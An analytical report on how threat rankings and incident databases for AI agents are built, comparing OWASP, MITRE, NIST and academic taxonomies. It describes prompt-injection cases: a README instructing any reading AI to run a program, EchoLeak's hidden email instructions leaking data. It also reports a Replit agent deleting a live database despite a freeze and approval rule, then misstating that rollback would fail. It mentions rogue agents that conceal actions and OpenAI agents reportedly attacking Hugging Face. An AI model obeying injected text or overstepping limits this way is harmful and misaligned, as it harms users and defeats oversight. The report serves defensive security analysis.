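# How threats to AI agents are ranked, and what evidence supports the rankings

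## What a ranking of attacks on AI agents claims

A ranking of threats to AI agents orders the ways an adversary can turn an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, against the people who run it or rely on it. The best-known rankings come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its top-ten list of security risks in web applications. OWASP now maintains two AI lists, the Top 10 for LLM Applications (the OWASP LLM list), first published in 2023 with a latest edition from August 2026, and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (the OWASP Agentic list), published in December 2025. OWASP (2026) presents the entries of the LLM list as the most critical security risks facing applications built on large language models. "Most critical" can mean most frequent, most likely to succeed, most expensive or most urgent to fix, and the same ten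 entries can rank quite differently depending on which is meant.

### The agent and its openings

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web browser, a command line, a database or a mail account. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) surveys the field using a reference design in which a user supplies a goal, an optional planner breaks it into steps, the model picks a tool, and the surrounding software runs it. The result then becomes part of the agent's context, the text the model receives before its next choice. The loop repeats until the agent meets the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

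This loop makes agent security a separate subject from chatbot security. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, point out that many failures of a standalone model end with the generated text, unless a person or another program acts on it. In an agent, a manipulated input can alter a decision, which can alter a file or stored note that the agent may later read and use to make another decision.

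Outsiders can reach the loop through the content the agent reads. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant with web access and a command line, whose user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker who has no contact with the agent or its user has added a line to one project's README file, instructing any AI that reads it to download and run a program. If the assistant's software mixes the file's text with the assistant's instructions, the model may follow the attacker's order.

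An attacker can also take over an outside service that the agent trusts, such as a mail account, and feed the agent false results through its own tools. If the agent's memory persists between sessions, a planted entry can remain there long after the session that produced it. Plug-ins, code packages, model files and other components may have been tampered with before they are installed. Where several agents work together, each one reads messages from the others, any of which may be forged or come from an agent that an attacker already controls.

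Names for the resulting attacks vary, but a few recur. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, as in the README case. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 LLM list counts input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones, so an injection can occur without an attacker. Tool misuse is an agent's harmful use of a legitimate tool. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes it to ambiguous prompts, excess privileges and poisoned inputs. Memory poisoning is planting false or hostile material in what an agent stores or retrieves, so that it shapes the agent's later behaviour. Supply-chain compromise is tampering with a component the agent depends on. Excessive agency means that a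 system's builders gave it more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which comes up often in this literature, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. MCP makes it easy to add tools, and each added tool is another component to trust. OWASP (2025) cites an exploit involving GitHub's MCP connection as its example of a supply-chain vulnerability.

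These names describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection and memory poisoning are attacks on an agent's input and stored state, respectively. Tool misuse is something the agent does, possibly as a result of such an attack. Excessive agency is a design fault that exists before any attack. The README attack is both prompt injection and tool misuse, and it is also a case of excessive agency if the assistant didn't need an unrestricted command line. Ranking them all in one list therefore means, to some extent, ranking causes against their own effects. The main taxonomies handle these overlaps differently.

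### Threats, attempts, incidents and risks

Security writing uses its basic terms loosely, which makes rankings imprecise too. A glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) clears up some of this. It defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation through an information system. Most of its definitions of *vulnerability* describe a weakness that a threat source could exploit. A system can therefore face a threat without having a matching weakness, or have a weakness for years that nobody attacks.

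An attack attempt is an actual try by an adversary, whether or not it succeeds. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, the standard behind the Open FAIR method of risk analysis, calls a hacker's failed attack on a web server a "threat event" and reserves the term "loss event" for attacks that succeed.

"Incident" is broader than either. NIST's definition of *security incident* includes any occurrence that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, along with violations of security policy. An incident under this definition may have caused no harm. The same glossary page also gives a definition from US federal law that requires actual or imminent jeopardy, so two people following NIST could count different numbers of incidents in the same logs.

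In NIST's definition, *risk* is typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. It is the only one of the five terms that combines both.

Even careful sources use security terms inconsistently. NIST uses "vulnerability" to mean a weakness, while the Open Group uses it to mean the probability that an attempt becomes a loss. OWASP's account of how it made its first LLM list calls the same items "potential vulnerabilities" and then "43 distinct threats", and the 2026 edition calls its entries risks. This inconsistency matters more in a ranking than in conversation, because readers can't tell whether first place means the most common weakness, the most active adversary or the largest loss.

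A taxonomy sorts attacks into classes without having to order them. In a footnote, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes types of threat as "nominal rather than assessable", meaning that they are names and not quantities. A ranking puts classes in order, so it needs some quantity to order them by, whether or not its compilers say what that is. A severity score is a number for one vulnerability or event, usually for how bad the result would be. It doesn't measure how often anyone attempts the attack, and the NIST guide notes that severity in general depends on context. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart its entries are, so the first may represent ten times the loss of the second or only one per cent more.

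### The expected-loss equation

One equation holds these quantities together:

expected yearly loss = exposures × attempts per exposure × P(success given attempt) × loss per success

The first term in the equation is the number of exposures per year. An exposure is an occasion when an attack could reach an agent, such as when the agent reads an outside web page. Multiplying exposures by attempts per exposure gives attempts per year. P(success given attempt) is the share of those attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so multiplying by it gives successful attacks per year. The last term converts that number into an amount of money.

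The equation closely resembles The Open Group's scheme, which multiplies the frequency of contact between attacker and asset by the probability that the attacker acts, the vulnerability (expressed as a probability), and the magnitude of loss. The one difference is that The Open Group's probability of action cannot exceed one, whereas the equation can count several attempts on a single web page. For rare attacks, the two give nearly the same result.

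Invented figures for one imaginary company show what the choice of term does to an order.

| Attack class | Exposures per year | Attempts per exposure | Attempts per year | P(success given attempt) | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 1,000,000 pages read | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2% | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Memory poisoning | 50,000 notes stored | 1 in 2,500 | 20 | 30% | 6 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
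| Supply-chain compromise | 200 components installed | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 | $400,000 | $40,000 |

Indirect prompt injection ranks first by number of attempts, and supply-chain compromise ranks last. Memory poisoning ranks first by number of successful attacks, which is roughly what a complete log of breaches would show. Supply-chain compromise ranks first by probability of success, loss per success and expected yearly loss. All of these rankings are correct, and someone could publish any of them as a top three.

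The top place in the last column also depends on the assumed share of malicious components. If one component in 10,000 is malicious, instead of one in 1,000, the expected loss from supply-chain compromise falls to $4,000, and the class drops from first place to last. The company could hardly tell from its own records which figure is right, because with 200 installations a year it would see no malicious component in about 82% of years under the higher figure and about 98% under the lower.

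An expected loss is an average, so it may not match the loss in any actual year. The $40,000 in the table is the average when roughly nine years in ten have no loss and one has a loss of $400,000. The Open Group observes that most losses from information systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. Two classes with equal expected losses can therefore need different treatment, especially in a company that one bad year would ruin.

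The third term, P(success given attempt), can mislead in a subtler way. The Open Group's scheme assumes that its factors are independent, but attackers choose their targets. The NIST guide calls this threat shifting. Adversaries respond to safeguards by changing their timing, target or method, and the more sophisticated ones tend to take the easiest route. For example, a well-defended deployment might face 10 attempts a year with a 2% success rate, while a weak one faces 190 attempts with an 18% success rate. Together they suffer 34.4 successful attacks a year. Averaging the two success rates gives 10%, which would predict 20 successes from the 200 attempts. The equation still holds if P(success given attempt) is averaged over attempts, which gives 17.2% here. A laboratory that tests both systems the same number of times would measure the 10%.

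Excessive agency does not fit naturally into such a table as its own row, because nobody attempts it. It increases the losses in other rows by making a hijacked agent more likely to be able to do what the attacker wants, and more damaging when it does. An analyst could count accidents as attempts, as The Open Group does with its example of a technician who trips over a power cord, and then include the harm that an agent with too much power does by mistake. If a ranking lists excessive agency separately from prompt injection, the analyst has either done something like this or counted part of the same loss twice.

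### What evidence bears on each term

Exposures are counts of how many agents a company runs, how many outside pages those agents read, and how many components they load. The company's own logs record these numbers. Dividing a count of attacks by the number of exposures gives a rate.

Evidence about attempts per exposure has to come from the field, through blocked attacks in live traffic, searches of public pages for planted instructions, or decoy systems set up to attract attackers. Tests cannot supply it, because the tester decides how many attempts there are. The Open Group names three things that drive an attacker's decision to act, all of which can change even if the agent stays the same: the value of what the attacker could gain, the effort required, and the risk of getting caught.

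Experiments measure P(success given attempt) better than the other terms, but only for a stated attacker and a stated defence. The Open Group compares a control to a rope, whose tensile strength matters if the danger is a heavy weight but not if it is fire. Experiments also cover some kinds of attack much more than others. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and closely examined 22 that attacked working agents and released code, data or other materials. Those 22 concentrate on prompts and reasoning, memory and tools, mostly in single agents, and do much less with complex groups of agents or attacks that unfold over a long time. Baek and colleagues limit this finding to the studies they selected, but a lack of test results is still a poor reason to rank a class of attack low.

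Loss per success is the hardest term to estimate. The Open Group counts six forms of loss (lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage and damaged reputation) and reports that data on their size have historically been scarce. Many organisations do not measure their losses, and those that do often count only staff hours and equipment.

Two kinds of evidence can reflect several terms at once. Counts of publicly recorded incidents combine the first three terms with the chance that somebody notices the event and discloses it. Expert judgement can reflect any one term, or all of them together, without the expert saying which. The 2026 LLM list puts prompt injection first even though, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, relatively few recorded incidents involve it, so the list's order does not simply follow incident counts. How OWASP combines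 such counts with expert votes is a separate question.

The equation also has to be applied to a particular party. The Open Group measures loss from the standpoint of the party that bears it, while a published list is addressed to everyone. According to the NIST guide, an organisation without database management systems is not vulnerable to SQL injection, an old attack on databases, however common the attack may be elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions is not exposed to attacks that poison such memory, wherever those attacks fall in a general ranking.

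### Who uses the rankings

OWASP addresses the 2026 LLM list to developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. Their needs depend on how they use it. The least demanding use is compliance mapping, a table that links each entry to the controls or clauses of another framework. One example is FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, refers to entries of the Agentic list in its own AI governance framework. OWASP maps the LLM list to NIST's work, to MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems) and to CWE (a catalogue of software weaknesses). A mapping uses only the names and definitions of the classes, so it would work just as well if the list were alphabetical. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that the list sets no rules or certification requirements,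 so it doesn't oblige anyone to make a mapping.

Security teams use the LLM list as a coverage checklist, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, both for threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker might proceed) and for red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults). A checklist should include every important threat, but its order matters only when a team doesn't have time to test them all.

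Budgeting depends on the order of a ranking more than other decisions do. The NIST guide lists the funding of security programmes among the decisions that risk assessments inform, but even a perfect ranking by expected loss is not enough to set a budget, because some losses are cheaper to reduce than others. Suppose the imaginary company above could halve its $40,000 loss from supply-chain compromise by spending $10,000 on vetting components, and could remove 60% of its $10,000 loss from indirect prompt injection with a $1,000 filter. Vetting would save two dollars for each dollar spent and the filter would save six, so the company should buy the filter first, even though indirect prompt injection ranks second.

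## How attack classes are defined in the main taxonomies

People have to decide which attacks belong together before they can count them or vote on them. Seven schemes group attacks in different ways. Three come from OWASP, and one each from MITRE, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body for cloud security) and a 2026 academic review. OWASP presents two of its schemes as top tens. The other five schemes, including its third, sort attacks without ordering them by importance.

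### What each scheme sorts by

OWASP divides its 2026 LLM list by kind of risk, and it interprets "risk" broadly. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the ten entries in order. The first five are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. The sixth is unbounded consumption, which is runaway use of computing power, often because an attacker has found a way to trigger it with little effort. The seventh is misinformation. The eighth is exposure of hidden context, which is material that the model receives but the user can't see, such as the operator's instructions and the descriptions of tools. The ninth covers weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can search for it. An attacker who obtains them may be able to reconstruct the text. The tenth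 is improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to another program without checking it. The order comes from a weighted mix of expert votes and incident data.

The Agentic list describes ways an agent can go wrong. Its ten entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation and rogue agents. OWASP numbers them ASI01 to ASI10 but doesn't explain in its announcement what quantity, if any, determines the order.

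In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the leaders of the LLM project say that the LLM list applies while a model is a component inside an application, and the Agentic list applies once the model becomes an actor, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences. This boundary is hard to maintain because excessive agency, third on the LLM list, is about models that act. Invicti notes that the entry now refers readers to the Agentic list.

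OWASP published its longer catalogue, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, before the Agentic list and updated it to version 1.1 when the list appeared. The catalogue names the threats to each part of an agent in turn, from reasoning and memory to tools, identity, human oversight and groups of agents. It numbers the threats for reference only.

The MITRE and NIST taxonomies cover all kinds of AI systems, including those that classify or predict. MITRE organises ATLAS by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and then by technique (the method). It links techniques to documented cases, so an analyst can describe one incident as a chain of several techniques. The 2025 edition of NIST's AI 100-2 divides attacks first by whether the target system predicts or generates, and then by the attacker's objective: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse or supply chain. An attack that serves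 several objectives therefore appears several times. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) compare both taxonomies with a simpler scheme of their own. They point out that in NIST's, Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs are the same attacks classified under two objectives, and Model Poisoning has three separate identifiers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO, from 2025, sorts threats by where in the system they arise. It has seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem where agents operate. An analyst looks for threats within each layer and between layers. PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an open-source project that has assigned MAESTRO layers to 50 documented incidents.

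Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, sort by mechanism. They extracted 284 distinct attacks from 98 papers, advisories and incident reports, and gave each attack exactly one of eight classes according to its "decisive causal mechanism":

- Prompt injection and action hijacking: the model treats outside data as instructions.
- Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks: the attacker manipulates the interface through which the agent finds or calls a tool.
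- Memory and retrieval poisoning: the attack can't work without a poisoned store, which must do more than deliver instructions.
- Multi-agent attacks: passing something from agent to agent is central to the attack.
- Backdoors: an implanted behaviour waits for a trigger.
- Computer-use and coding-agent attacks: the attacker exploits the way such an agent executes commands or code.
- Skills and supply-chain attacks: a reusable package or other component is essential.
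- Goal, task and planning manipulation: the attacker alters how the agent selects goals or breaks up its work.

Everything else about an attack, including its entry point, objective, impact and persistence, goes into separate fields. The README attack described earlier, which used a line of text to make a coding assistant run a program, would count as prompt injection. If the same project also contained a malicious installation script, that would be a second attack, probably in the supply-chain class, because it would work through code rather than through the model following an instruction.

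People can disagree about which condition is "decisive". Truong-Le and colleagues assign malicious instructions in an MCP tool's description to the tool class because the attacker manipulated the tool's interface. But the attack also requires the model to treat the description as an order, which is the defining feature of the prompt-injection class. Since both conditions are necessary, a coding rule has to specify which one determines the class.

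### One flaw under seven schemes

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. Aim Security, a security firm, disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email as background, follow the instructions and put private data in a web address. The employee's software would then load the address automatically, sending the data outside the company without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

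| Scheme | Sorts by | Ranks its classes? | Label for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list (2026) | Kind of risk | Yes | Prompt Injection (1st), Sensitive Information Disclosure (2nd) or Improper Output Handling (10th) |
| OWASP Agentic list (2025) | Way in which an agent goes wrong | Numbered, with no stated measure | Agent Goal Hijack |
| OWASP's *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* | Part of the agent under threat | No | Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation |
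| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic, then technique | No | LLM Prompt Injection, then LLM Data Leakage |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Type of system, then attacker's objective | No | Indirect Prompt Injection or Compromising Connected Resources |
| MAESTRO | Layer of the system | No | Data Operations (where the email enters) and Agent Frameworks (where it takes effect) |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Decisive causal mechanism | No | Prompt Injection and Action Hijacking |

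The Agentic label comes from OWASP itself. The others come from applying each scheme's definitions to the case, and another analyst could defend different choices. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, EchoLeak counts as prompt injection under the coding rules because the document store only delivered the instructions. It might also seem to fit memory and retrieval poisoning, since Copilot found the email by searching that store.

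The labels describe different stages of EchoLeak. Prompt injection is how the attacker got in, goal hijack is what happened to the agent, and disclosure is the harm the company would have suffered. Improper output handling also applies, because Invicti reports that the 2026 entry covers software that automatically loads external URLs in a model's output. Someone tallying incidents by the LLM list could therefore count EchoLeak as evidence for the entry ranked first, second or tenth.

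The attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant, also fits more than one class. Someone tampered with the instructions in its extension for a popular code editor, and a syntax error happened to stop the destructive part from running. OWASP's Agentic list gives the case as its example of tool misuse, while DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) discusses it under excessive agency. It would also fit supply-chain compromise, since the attacker altered a component that users had installed.

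### Causes and consequences in the same list

OWASP's LLM project acknowledges that its ten entries are of different kinds. According to DCOD, the 2026 edition arranges them in three concentric rings, and an attack moves inwards through them. The outer ring contains the entry points: prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. The middle ring contains the amplifiers, which carry an attack further or make it worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. The centre contains the impacts: disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

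The ranking puts threats from different rings in a single list. Its top three are an entry point (prompt injection), an impact (disclosure) and an amplifier (excessive agency). A single attack that enters through prompt injection, uses permissions the agent does not need and leaks data would be evidence for all three.

Suppose a company has ten incidents, each costing $1,000. In six, prompt injection leads to disclosure. In two, prompt injection leads to a runaway computing bill. In the last two, a mistake in access rights leads to disclosure without injection. Injection and disclosure each account for $8,000 of losses, although the company lost only $10,000. The two classes tie for first place, but they share six incidents, so a filter that stopped every injection would also cut the losses from disclosure to $2,000.

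Ranking within each ring would avoid most of this double counting and let readers compare entries of the same kind. Keeping OWASP's order would give three lists: injection, supply chain and poisoning among the entry points; excessive agency, hidden context, embeddings and output handling among the amplifiers; and disclosure, consumption and misinformation among the impacts. Some entries would still belong to two rings. For example, Invicti notes that if hidden context includes a password, exposing it is itself a disclosure of sensitive information.

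Dehghantanha separates causes from consequences more thoroughly, recording an attack's entry point and its goal in different columns. Some goals are "enablers", such as gaining privileges or a lasting foothold, and others are "outcomes", such as stealing data or money. EchoLeak would have "prompt/content" as its entry point and data exfiltration as its goal, so there would be no need to choose between the two labels. But the scheme lists supply-chain compromise as both an entry point and a goal, and subverting an agent's integrity can be either an enabler or an outcome. Baek and colleagues go further and allow several labels on each of four dimensions: the part affected, the trust boundary crossed, the security property violated and the kind of agent on which researchers have tried the attack. They argue that a single dimension can hide an attack's path, such as from a tool's output into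 memory and then to an unauthorised action.

Labeling an attack on several dimensions describes it better but doesn't produce a single ranking, so anyone compiling a top ten still has to choose which dimension to rank by. The mixed list can also be useful as a checklist, because readers can find the problem they're responsible for under a familiar name, such as disclosure for a data-protection officer or output handling for a developer. A list restricted to entry points would leave out the two access-rights incidents in the example above.

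### Splitting a class can change its rank

Even when a list contains only causes, its ranking depends on how its compilers divide them into categories. If 60 of 100 incident records describe prompt injection and 40 describe supply-chain compromise, prompt injection ranks first. But if the compilers split prompt injection into direct injection, which a user types in, with 25 records, and indirect injection, with 35, supply-chain compromise ranks first, even though the incidents are the same.

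A leading class stays first after a split only if its largest part has more records than the second-largest class. Injection would have stayed first if it had been split into 45 and 15. To stay first after any split into two, a class needs more than twice as many records as the second-largest class, and for any split into six it needs more than six times as many.

Kiribuchi and colleagues have one class for prompt injection, which their comparison matches to six entries in NIST's taxonomy and four techniques in ATLAS. NIST lists indirect injection separately, while the OWASP LLM list puts all prompt injection in one entry. OWASP's two lists also differ on memory attacks. Invicti reports that the LLM list's 2026 prompt-injection entry covers injections that persist in memory, whereas the Agentic list has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning.

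Splitting works differently if the ranking uses an average, such as loss per incident. If the 60 injection records average $1,000 in losses and supply-chain incidents average $1,200, injection ranks second. But if the 35 indirect cases average $1,600 and the 25 direct ones $160, splitting the class puts indirect injection first. No part of a split class can have a larger total than the whole, but one part will have a higher average unless the parts' averages are equal. A compiler who favours a particular attack could therefore get it to the top by merging classes in a ranking by totals or splitting them in a ranking by averages.

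The same sensitivity appears in the data behind *Agents of Chaos*, where tool attacks outnumber prompt injections by 70 to 57. If the coders had assigned seven of those tool attacks to prompt injection, prompt injection would have led by 64 to 63. Two coders worked independently before a resolver settled their differences, and they chose the same class for 79% of the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75. That is respectable, but the coders still chose different classes for 34 attacks. The lead of 13 is small compared with this uncertainty about labels, although the disagreements don't prove that the order is wrong, since not all of them concerned tools and injection.

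The coders disagreed more about what counted as one attack. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct entries were common to both. Truong-Le and colleagues allowed a separate record for a different mechanism, entry point or activation condition, but not for a different wording, victim model, objective or impact. Such rules make coders' decisions easier to check, but coders still have to use judgment. The review keeps its other fields separate from the class, so readers who dislike the eight classes can regroup the attacks and check whether the order changes.

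New editions also change what some classes cover. In 2026, OWASP added fine-tuning attacks to data and model poisoning, and widened system prompt leakage into hidden context exposure. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth even though its definition grew. A wider definition can only add incidents to a class, so the new wording alone can't have caused this fall. But when an entry rises while its definition grows, the two lists don't show how much of the rise reflects a growing threat.

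### Short lists and layered schemes

Limiting a list to ten entries encourages broad classes. When a new kind of attack appears, the compilers can either replace an existing entry or expand one to include it. Help Net Security reports that OWASP expanded its prompt injection entry in 2026 to include instructions hidden in images or audio.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to this kind of grouping because attacks with the same name may need different defences. In Chu's example, "adversarial inputs" covers both a mathematically tuned change to a model's input and a document that poisons an agent's memory. The first needs a defence in the model and the second needs one in the software that manages memory, so a defender can't tell from the label alone where to put the defence.

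Chu's alternative has seven layers: foundation, cognition, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, ecosystem and governance. A second axis has four classes based on how long an attack takes to become apparent. The first three are within one call to the model, within a session and across sessions. The fourth covers attacks that work through something built into the model itself, possibly with no identifiable payload. Chu placed 116 papers in the resulting grid of 28 cells.

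The objection to "adversarial inputs", which is not an OWASP entry, also applies to prompt injection in OWASP's 2026 LLM list. That label covers both an instruction on a web page that takes effect at once and the same instruction stored in memory until a later session. Ending the session may be enough to stop the immediate version, but the stored version remains until someone finds and removes it. A security team could therefore mark "prompt injection" as tested after checking only the immediate version.

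Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack localised at another. The theorem covers only localised attacks, and many attacks on agents cross layers, as Chu stresses. A poisoned memory, for example, usually does damage only when the agent uses it to call a tool, so a check on tool calls can stop that action without detecting the poisoned memory. Restricting an agent's permissions also limits the harm from many kinds of attack, whichever layer they enter through. The LLM project's leaders similarly tell developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Broad labels are therefore less of a problem for controls that contain damage than for those that detect attacks.

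Finer schemes leave fewer incidents in each class. The 50 incidents in the crosswalk described by PkgStats would average about seven per layer across seven layers, but fewer than two per cell across 28 cells, too few to rank the cells. Finer schemes may also be harder to apply consistently. The two coders for *Agents of Chaos* agreed on an attack's class 79% of the time, but on which part of the system a safeguard acts upon only 41% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37. Chu's layers require a similar judgement, and Chu coded all the papers alone, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have chosen the same cells.

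The objection is strong when a short list is used to decide where defences go, but weaker when it is used to decide which problems to look at first, because a few broad classes with many incidents each are easier to compare. Chu's own practical advice groups defences under seven common classes of attack, each spanning several layers. A team could likewise keep OWASP's ten names and divide an entry by layer when designing tests and controls for it.

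### Failures without an attacker, and agents that attack

The schemes also differ in what they include. Misinformation is seventh on the 2026 LLM list, and it doesn't require an attacker. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that files an urgent report about a nonexistent security flaw, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. Truong-Le and colleagues would leave this case out because they exclude ordinary model errors and hallucinations. They would include it if an outsider had planted text in the code to make the assistant file the same false report.

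The best argument for counting both mistakes and attacks is that the engineer loses three hours either way. The leaders of the LLM project reason similarly. According to Help Net Security, they call misinformation a system-level failure because a model's output now leads to tool calls, code and authorisations, so a wrong answer can cause financial loss or a security incident. Limiting an agent's permissions helps against both mistakes and attacks. The victim may not know which occurred, since the logs may show only that the agent did something harmful.

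The argument for separating attacks from errors is that attackers, unlike errors, adapt to defences, which is known as threat shifting. A check that catches half of a model's mistakes will probably keep catching about half while the model and its tasks stay the same, but a filter that catches half of all injections may catch fewer once attackers adjust to it. A count that mixes the two is therefore a poor guide to what will happen after a defence is added. Mixing them also changes the ranking. OWASP's incident data helped lift misinformation from ninth place to seventh, but a list restricted to attacks would leave it out, and the three entries below it would each move up one place.

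The taxonomies also disagree about agents that do harm on their own initiative. The last entry on the Agentic list, rogue agents, covers what OWASP describes as misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Its example is an incident at Replit, a coding platform, where an agent deleted a customer's live database. In most other entries, the agent is the attacker's target or instrument. Chu excludes people who use AI to write malware or phishing messages, but includes agents that find and exploit software flaws by themselves, arguing that designers need to know what they must contain. Truong-Le and colleagues include only attacks that affect, or aim to affect, an agent's behaviour.

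*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) states that a group of OpenAI's own agents likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OWASP's rogue-agents entry fits what the agents did, but Hugging Face could record the same event as an intrusion by an outsider. The rules of *Agents of Chaos* would probably exclude it because the agents were the attackers, not the target.

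## How incidents are recorded and counted

The number of incidents in a class depends on how the class is defined, where a database's compilers look for events, which events they include, which reports they treat as duplicates and how they label the remaining events. The compilers' choices help explain why one collection that covers AI agents had 7,725 entries in June 2026 while another had 487 in September.

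### One deletion in several databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software businesses, was testing a Replit coding agent when it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to live systems, and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data, but he recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of development and live databases.

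*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) counts this as realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. It counts EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described earlier, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

The Replit deletion became public because Lemkin posted about it on social media. Journalists reported on the posts, and the databases used their articles as sources. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database groups five news reports of the deletion under one incident. Following a written guide, the database's human editors check that a report concerns a specific event, that AI passes a "but-for" test (roughly, that the harm would not have happened without it), and that the harm is more than ordinary friction. They also check that a later article or lawsuit has not been mistaken for a new event.

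Grouping reports this way greatly reduces the total. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a collection of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. A count of reports would mostly measure what journalists like to write about. For example, the database has 29 reports about a security robot that ended up in a fountain in 2017, and five about Replit.

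The editors also group repeated harms. If the same agent deleted another customer's database for the same reason, they would file the event as a "variant" of the Replit incident instead of giving it a new number. The incident count therefore reflects how many different failures have occurred more than how often they occur.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automates most of the recording and counting of incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the steps. A commercial service groups news articles into events, and language models sort the AI-related ones into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common classification. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the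 monitor and merges it with any that match. Articles that appear after the first four days are likely to become a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can be counted more than once. The page gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and around 30 in another.

Automatic labels can also be wrong about the harm. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes a machine-written explanation that refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. This may be because the monitor generates its summary and labels when it adds an event, and this entry is dated four days before Fortune's article. An analyst who scored severity from the label would rate the deletion as worse than it was.

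It is hard to say how often such mistakes occur. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers, but on only 10 incidents. The tracker automatically relabels the AI Incident Database's reports, and MIT states that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Even that level of agreement could leave many errors, since the experts who coded attacks for *Agents of Chaos* chose different classes about a fifth of the time.

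### A broad collection of events, flaws and tests

The collection with 7,725 entries is *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which Guilherme Jr compiled and distributes as a software package called genai-incidents. The documentation for version 2.0.0, from May 2026, admits four kinds of entry:

- real exploitation, breaches or misuse involving generative or agentic AI
- publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in AI software
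- attacks that researchers have demonstrated credibly and written up
- findings from red teams with enough detail for others to reproduce them

Every entry needs at least one link to an outside source. Cases of unfairness or bias stay out unless they also involve a security problem, such as stolen data.

Under these rules, an entry does not have to describe an event that affected anyone. At the AI Incident Database, by contrast, editors call a vulnerability that nobody has exploited an "issue" and keep it separate from incidents.

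genai-incidents finds vulnerabilities by searching public registers for 56 keywords. Most of these registers identify each software flaw by a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The search misses a flaw in an agent if the flaw's description contains none of the keywords, so the total depends on which keywords are chosen. The search can also include ordinary web flaws that affect AI software. The count partly reflects how much AI software exists and how closely people inspect it.

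The dataset also includes entries from two testing tools, garak and promptfoo. Garak runs prepared attacks, called probes, against a language model to see which ones work. The dataset has one entry for each garak probe and one for each of promptfoo's testing plug-ins and strategies. A probe has no victim or date of occurrence. If a developer split one probe into five, the dataset would gain four entries even though no new incident had occurred.

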